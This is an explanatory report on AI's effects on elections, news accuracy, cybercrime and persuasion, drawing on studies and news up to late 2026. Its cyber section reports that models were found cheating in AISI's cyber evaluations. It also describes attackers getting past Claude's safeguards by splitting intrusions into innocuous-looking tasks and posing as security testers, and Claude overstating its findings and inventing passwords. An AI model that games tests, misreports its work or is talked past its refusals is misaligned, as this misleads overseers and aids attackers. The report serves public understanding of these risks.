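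The predicted flood of AI disinformation in elections did not come. The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. OpenAI had stopped more than 20 attempts to influence elections worldwide with its models by October of that year, as SAN's *OpenAI* reported, but that figure doesn't measure whether the attempts had any effect. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution disagreed, arguing that disinformation had succeeded in shaping the story of the campaign, as InsideHook's *What Effect Can AI Chatbots Have on Voters?* noted. West may be right about disinformation in general, but people spread plenty of it without AI, so his argument does little to support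 the prediction.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. For the November 2026 midterm elections, it found more than $187 million, spent on close to 300 ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The true figure is probably higher, because the project depends on news coverage and student coders to spot the ads, as its researchers explained in Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). Only 27% of the ads it had found by mid-October carried an AI disclaimer.

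Much of this material was too absurd to deceive anyone. One ad in Michigan showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed hiding with his allies in a Trojan horse. Some was closer to disinformation, such as a realistic video of El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, Republicans made an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico that recited his real social media posts and added remarks he had never made.

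More than 90% of the spending on AI-generated political ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, as KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported. The Democrats El-Sayed and Talarico both won. These results are only limited evidence that the ads didn't work, because polls had predicted a Democratic victory and the Republicans could have lost by more without the ads. Measuring the effect would require showing the ads to randomly chosen voters and comparing them with voters who hadn't seen them. Strategists' opinions are no substitute, since they thought the ads were effective in March, when The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) appeared, and ineffective after the defeat. The results make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one, which could matter in a close race.

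Foreign campaigns also fell short. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention from their own circles. A Russian operation, Doppelgänger, published more than 150,000 posts on X from over 50 fake accounts and used more than 1,000 bots to boost them. CNA's experts warned that some interference may still be undiscovered and that private messaging apps are especially hard to study. The American government had cut its election protection teams in 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had set up their own election units, which may have helped limit interference.

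### Is supply the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted much of this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read. Most people saw few of them, and the small group of very interested readers who consumed the most already had plenty, so additional stories would mostly go unread. Better fakes would not matter much either, since propagandists could already produce good ones and often did well with a real photograph and a false caption. The evidence suggested that tailoring messages to each reader had small effects, and the sender still had to reach the right person.

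On this account, demand and distribution limit disinformation. Daniel Trielli, who studies media and democracy at the University of Maryland, made a similar point about demand in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025), saying that disinformation would be less of a problem if people were not so ready to believe it. Doppelgänger's 150,000 posts suggest that distribution is also a limit.

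AI can help disinformation reach more people by lowering the cost of getting it into established media. The Iranian operators had no large following of their own, but they reached the readers of the outlets that published them. To do this they needed seven plausible writers, articles in good English and a steady supply of emails to editors, all of which a language model makes cheaper. OpenAI found that campaigns that planted stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews in Taiwan and India with people who make political content and people who defend against it, concluded that the attention to deceptive deepfakes had obscured a more ordinary use of AI, which is to make propaganda work more efficient. Lower costs also let new competitors enter the market.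 An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that many more companies could now offer influence campaigns for hire.

This reply shows how AI could get around the obstacle that Simon, Altay and Mercier described, though this has not yet happened on a large scale. The Iranian campaign placed about six articles a month in outlets of modest size. The three researchers' argument still better describes what has happened so far. It would look weaker if such campaigns became common or regularly placed articles in publications with large audiences.

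### False answers that nobody intends

Chatbots can mislead people even when no one is running a disinformation campaign. Someone who asks a chatbot when to register to vote might get last year's deadline, and no one has to spread that false answer because the reader went looking for it. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of people worldwide in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, although only 1% called them their main source. Few users would notice a mistake by checking, because only 4% of respondents said they often or always clicked through to the original source.

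*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest audit by journalists. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, so the widely quoted 45% is not an error rate in the usual sense. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. In a like-for-like comparison with an earlier round that the BBC ran alone, the share of answers with any significant problem in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37%.

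Newer tests have used better models and different methods. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, in six languages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) compared six models' answers about voting rules in ten American states with official sources. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on false claims already in circulation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots.

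| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | Audience questions about news, mid-2025 | 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems |
| NewsGuard | Ten false claims in the news, January 2026 | Chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions on same-day news, February 2026 | The four best chatbots were wrong 4–10% of the time |
| Bloomberg Government | Forum AI's election questions, reported May 2026 | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
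| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting questions in English, June 2026 | 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate |

These rates measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Chatbots score higher on multiple-choice questions, for example. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points on average. Accuracy also varies by language. It was 79% on the Hindi questions, against 89–91% for the other languages, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of answers in English were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 18% in Spanish.

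The wording of a question can matter even more. When Suzgun and colleagues added small factual errors to some questions, as a forgetful user might, chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% to between 19% and 70%. Yet when NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. This is probably because chatbots can find fact-checks of well-known propaganda, but nobody publishes a fact-check of one user's mistaken memory. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, more than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot failed to find the right source.

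Chatbots' mistakes about voting probably had little effect on the midterms. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about voting and 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, about 1% of adults would have received a bad answer. That estimate may be too high for the country as a whole, because de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with changing rules and past controversies. The share will rise if chatbot use grows faster than the error rate falls.

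Users also get little warning of which answers are bad. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The answers were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, whom Andy Burnham had replaced in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots gave right and outdated answers in the same confident tone, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

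### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do harm by making real evidence easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend." Once people know that software can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can say it is fake. The politician doesn't have to prove this, because leaving supporters unsure is enough.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal and then of a response the researchers had made up for the politician. When the scandal was reported in writing, the false claim won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence. When participants saw the scandal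 on video, the claim was largely ineffective. The false claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

The reassuring result for video may not last, because it depends on people regarding video as hard to fake, and American voters have since seen a campaign full of realistic AI ads. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that a slow loss of trust in institutions was a bigger threat than changed votes, and that election results could not show it.

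In a paper included in Annenberg Press' *International Journal of Communication Publishes a Special Section on Generative AI* (2025), Marina Tulin and colleagues found that exposure to information about generative AI makes news less believable. A campaign that teaches people to suspect fakes could therefore make them doubt accurate reporting too, unless it gives them some way to tell the two apart.

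## How much has AI changed cybercrime?

Cheap AI labour should help cybercriminals more than it has helped propagandists, because a propagandist needs an audience while a thief may need only one distracted employee or forgotten server. So far, AI has made familiar crimes faster and cheaper, and has opened some of them to people with little skill. In tests, the best models can now take over a well-secured company network without human help. Investigators have not yet found a real attack of a kind that didn't exist before AI.

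### Where AI saves work

In a typical fraud, the criminal chooses victims, contacts them with a believable story, talks to them until they trust it, and then gets money or a password out of them. Language models save labour in the steps before the payment, which are mostly reading and writing. They help less with collecting the money, because the criminal still needs bank accounts that police cannot easily trace.

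The saving from AI matters most for scam messages tailored to one person, as Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018. Suppose researching and writing such a message takes $10 of labor, and one recipient in 500 loses $1,000. Each message then brings in $2 on average, so the criminal loses $8. If software produces the same message for 10 cents, the criminal makes $1.90.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI-written phishing emails work as well as those written by human experts. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The first group received generic phishing emails, and about 12% clicked on the link. Human experts wrote personalised emails to the second group, and 54% clicked. An AI system researched the third group online and wrote to them without human help, and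 54% also clicked. In the fourth group, where a person corrected the system's work, 56% clicked. With about 25 people in each group, the last three results are too close to tell apart. The system matched the experts with much less labour, although clicking on a link does not by itself complete a fraud.

Breaking into a company's network takes a wider range of skills. An intruder studies the target and finds a way in, often through a stolen password or a known flaw that nobody has fixed. From the first computer, the intruder looks for more passwords and uses them to reach more valuable machines, a process called lateral movement. Finally, the intruder copies the data, or locks it and demands payment. Each stage used to require somebody who knew the systems involved. A language model can supply much of that knowledge, write the code and keep trying when an attempt fails.

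### What models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and has separate corporate, management and research sections with modern protections. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

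On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrator control of the research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

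The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate on this network could plausibly be as low as 78%. A model with that rate would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even 78% would be high for a task that the previous model could not do at all.

The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once partly inside, but provides little evidence of whether they could get in from the internet.

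Other conditions made the test harder. The models worked alone, and AISI thought a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

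*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports large gains but a clearer upper limit in a different test, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are probably only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI.

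AI models have improved at cyber tasks faster than testers expected. AISI measures how long a cyber task takes a human expert and finds the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported, and later models have improved even faster than that. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks almost three times as long, and the second almost six times. The test scores should still be treated with some caution, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

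### What Anthropic sees of its own users

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed evidence of real attacks. In September 2025 it detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

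The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The system split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step.

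Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure can understate the role of the people involved, who chose the targets, decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, and approved which data to take. In an extortion case that Anthropic reported earlier in 2025, people directed the intrusions much more closely.

Despite the campaign's high degree of automation, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. They mostly used existing open-source security tools and built a system to connect them to the model, which made the method easy for others to copy.

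One case cannot show how attackers usually use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network:

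| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the attacker appeared, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. They added these rather than multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a high score. The score therefore measures how worried a defender should be and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

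The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and attackers who let an agent do the work probably leave more detail than those who ask a chatbot a few questions. A higher percentage also doesn't necessarily mean that the number of attacks went up, because it measures only the mix of accounts.

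Guru and colleagues called the use of Claude for lateral movement the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. The 54 accounts that used it this way had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, but some of that difference exists because the scoring gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement. A more informative finding is that an attacker's technical sophistication had only a weak correlation (0.28) with the rest of the score, which suggests that unskilled people were also getting dangerous help.

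The espionage group behind the 2025 campaign scored 100, the maximum, although several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because its system linked the techniques together and ran them with little supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. A suspected Russian espionage group had agents that tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it if it was detected. In one criminal case, attackers broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

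Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. The cases show that criminals as well as governments can now run largely automated intrusions, but not how many do.

### What British investigators see

The NCSC learns about attacks from the organisations that suffer them. On 24 November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using programs that let a model operate hacking tools by itself. Security professionals had originally built these programs to test their own defences. Attackers ran them on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on closed models they accessed through illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

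None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and their tools did nothing that a typical attacker could not already do. The programs were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This fits the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that AI would mainly improve existing techniques until 2027. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the agency had still not seen AI enable a new class of attack in a real incident by November 2026.

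The agency's annual totals show no obvious surge. It received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, notes that the previous year's review counted 429 incidents, 204 of them nationally significant. If the agency counted the same way both years, incidents fell by 21% and the most serious ones by 61%, while the accounts Anthropic was banning became more dangerous.

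These totals are weak evidence that AI has made little difference. They end just before the rise that the NCSC reported in November, they combine attacks with and without AI, and better defences could have hidden an increase in attempts. Statistics on how attacks begin also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started with phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a public-facing application or remote access service. These are all old methods, but a phishing email is counted the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

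An attack doesn't have to be new to do damage. In December 2026, Engadget reported that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack that used a familiar method.

### Why tests show more than field data

AISI tested the best available models with their safeguards off, but real attackers have to get around those safeguards or use a weaker model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into harmful cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Refusals therefore protect much better when the company also notices the failed attempts and bans the account.

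Company data has the opposite bias. Like OpenAI's reports on propagandists, Anthropic's figures leave out people who run open models on their own computers or who avoid detection.

Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model carried out an attack, a difficulty that Brundage and colleagues foresaw in 2018. The NCSC said the AI-run attacks it had seen generated a lot of suspicious activity and were easy to detect. If harder-to-detect ones are taking place, investigators may be recording them as ordinary break-ins.

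Real networks may also have people defending them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over Zero Energy, which would give a round-the-clock security team time to notice and cut it off, though the test did not measure how often a team would do so. Many smaller organisations have no such team. For them, an undefended simulation is fairly realistic, except that AISI's setup error gave the attackers a head start.

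Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases it describes involve weaker ones. In tests published in July 2026, AISI found that the best open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap held for the Astra models, anyone could download a model of similar skill in the first half of 2027, and no company could refuse their requests or ban their accounts. AISI warned, however, that its result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

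Even then, criminals may not change their methods right away, because they have little reason to pay for an advanced attack while they can still get in through old passwords and unpatched servers. Field data will probably continue to lag behind the tests, but a low count of AI attacks today is a poor predictor of the count a year from now.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on what each side can do after finding one.

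In the short run, attackers can act sooner. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something in somebody else's network, but a company whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server interrupts its own business. The company therefore needs tests, legal advice and internal agreement before letting the agent act. Chismon wants defenders to begin with low-risk tasks, such as advising a human, and he expects autonomous defence to struggle to keep up for now.

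The NCSC has told organisations to expect a surge of urgent software updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Testing and installing each update can be a burden. Until organisations do so, attackers can study the update to learn what the flaw was and exploit it, as some of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 cases raced to do.

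One argument that AI favors defenders is that it helps them remove more flaws. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. An earlier Claude model had found 22 in a previous version. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the better model, but a twelvefold difference is hard to explain by the change in Firefox version alone. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively.

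AI can also repair software flaws. In August 2025, seven teams' systems competed in a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to find and fix 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that they found 54 and fixed 43, at a cost of about $152 per fix. Today's models are much stronger, but the contest still shows why defence is hard, because the systems left 27 of the planted flaws unfixed and an attacker might need only one.

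In the long run, defenders have an advantage. A developer can search a program for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every user who installs it. If developers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers will have fewer left to find. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected roughly this outcome, with a "painful correction" for organisations that cannot use AI to defend themselves and a far better position in the end, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*.

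Holley's optimism is most convincing for software like Firefox, which has expert developers and updates itself on most users' computers. It is less convincing for an energy company whose decades-old control systems were never meant to be online and may be impossible to update. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. Average security could therefore improve while break-ins increase at the organisations least able to recover.

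The optimistic argument also fits fraud less well, because no software update can stop a person from believing a convincing story. Companies can limit the damage by changing what a deceived person can give away. Passkeys, for example, replace passwords with a login secret that stays on the user's device, so the user has no password to reveal. But they don't protect someone whom a scammer has persuaded to send money.

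Attackers have the advantage in near-term forecasts. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November 2026 of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents within months. His agency also thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until they pay). The NCSC's warnings call for some caution because part of its job is to persuade organisations to spend more on security. But its reasoning doesn't depend on further progress in AI. Attackers can already search for old weaknesses faster than many organisations can fix them, and Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

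## How well can AI systems persuade or manipulate people?

In experiments, a text conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions more than a campaign ad can, and more than a conversation with a champion debater or professional fundraiser. Most of the effect fades within months. The researchers paid their participants, and it is much harder to get people to discuss politics with a chatbot unpaid. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. There is less evidence on manipulation, and manipulative tactics have not reliably made chatbots more convincing.

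### How a persuasion experiment works

To measure persuasion, researchers ask participants to rate their agreement with a proposal, such as raising the minimum wage, from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot that argues for the proposal and others to a control group, which might chat about an unrelated subject. Then everyone rates the proposal again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation. The control group is needed because people often give a slightly different answer the second time, regardless of the conversation. In the better studies, researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect lasts.

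Suppose both groups start at 40, and the control group ends at 41 and the chatbot group at 51. The effect is 10 points. The chatbot could have moved everyone by 10 points or one person in five by 50, so the effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

An experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, shows how a shift in points relates to votes. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they recruited 2,306 US citizens, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively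 sway voters* (2026). Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 participants who had opposed Harris switched to her after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, and one in 35 who had opposed Trump switched to him after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot.

Shifts of this size are small for one person but large for a campaign. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. A candidate trailing 49% to 51% would win by converting one in 21 of the opponent's voters, if all of them had the conversation.

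Lin and colleagues found much larger effects, of about 10 points among opposition voters, when they repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. Americans may have been harder to persuade because most already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. About a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month.

### More claims, less accuracy

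The largest study of why chatbots persuade people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* the same week. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so studies that only test written messages probably underestimate how persuasive chatbots are.

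Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would move a participant most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size, so the safeguards on commercial chatbots would not stop a determined propagandist from building something similar.

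The researchers also gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the participant's moral values. The most successful instruction, to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible, had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

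The extra claims were less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Chatbots set up this way made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (roughly 6.6 claims) were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (roughly 0.9) were inaccurate.

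David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, Waldron reported. If he is right, the false claims result from the demand for so many facts and are not themselves what persuades people. In one of the *Science* experiments, researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This supports Rand's explanation only weakly, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points.

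False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, and people rarely notice them. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A campaign whose chatbot invents evidence therefore runs little risk of its audience noticing. The chatbot may also make false claims without the campaign intending it. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, yet those that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

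Telling a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the instruction from the *Science* study word for word. In their first experiment, it reduced the share of people GPT-4.1 persuaded from 17.1% to 12.7% and made little difference for models from three other companies.

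Chatbots can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory exchange three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, describes the resulting drop in belief as large and durable, and notes that other ways of reducing such beliefs tend not to work. It also notes that the experiment had no human persuaders for comparison, so it cannot show that AI is better at this than people. In later work by some of the same researchers, the arguments still succeeded when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the evidence persuaded them rather than any special trust in machines. Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others have since found that chatbots can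 also talk people into conspiracy theories when instructed to.

### The disagreement over personal data

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern "microtargeting", in which a campaign uses what it knows about each person to choose the argument most likely to work. The two main experiments on chatbots produced conflicting results about how much this helps.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters, human and AI, received personal information about their opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

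Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is. If 30% of people would move towards a human debater's position, odds 81.7% higher mean that about 44% would move towards GPT-4's. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with an increase in the odds of anywhere from 26% to 161%.

The *Science* study found a much smaller benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the arguments, including training on participants' age, gender, party and stated reasons for their opinions. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. The two studies used different measures and forms of personalisation, so they do not directly contradict each other. The *Science* study is still better evidence because it involved far more people and compared personalised chatbots with unpersonalised ones, while the debate study's headline result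 compares a personalised chatbot with a human.

The benefit may be small because the conversation already gives a chatbot the information it needs. When someone objects that a higher minimum wage would close the local café, the chatbot can address that argument, and knowing the person's age and party may add little. If this explanation is right, limits on political campaigns' use of personal data would protect privacy but do little to make chatbots less persuasive.

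### Chatbots against ads and expert humans

A chatbot that moves opinions by 10 points changes politics only if existing methods move them less. In 2025, the evidence was that existing methods worked at least as well as chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared two of Anthropic's Claude models with videos by human advocates, including real campaign ads, and found no sign that the chatbots were more persuasive.

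In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, though Grok was still more persuasive than the video. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation lasted seven turns.

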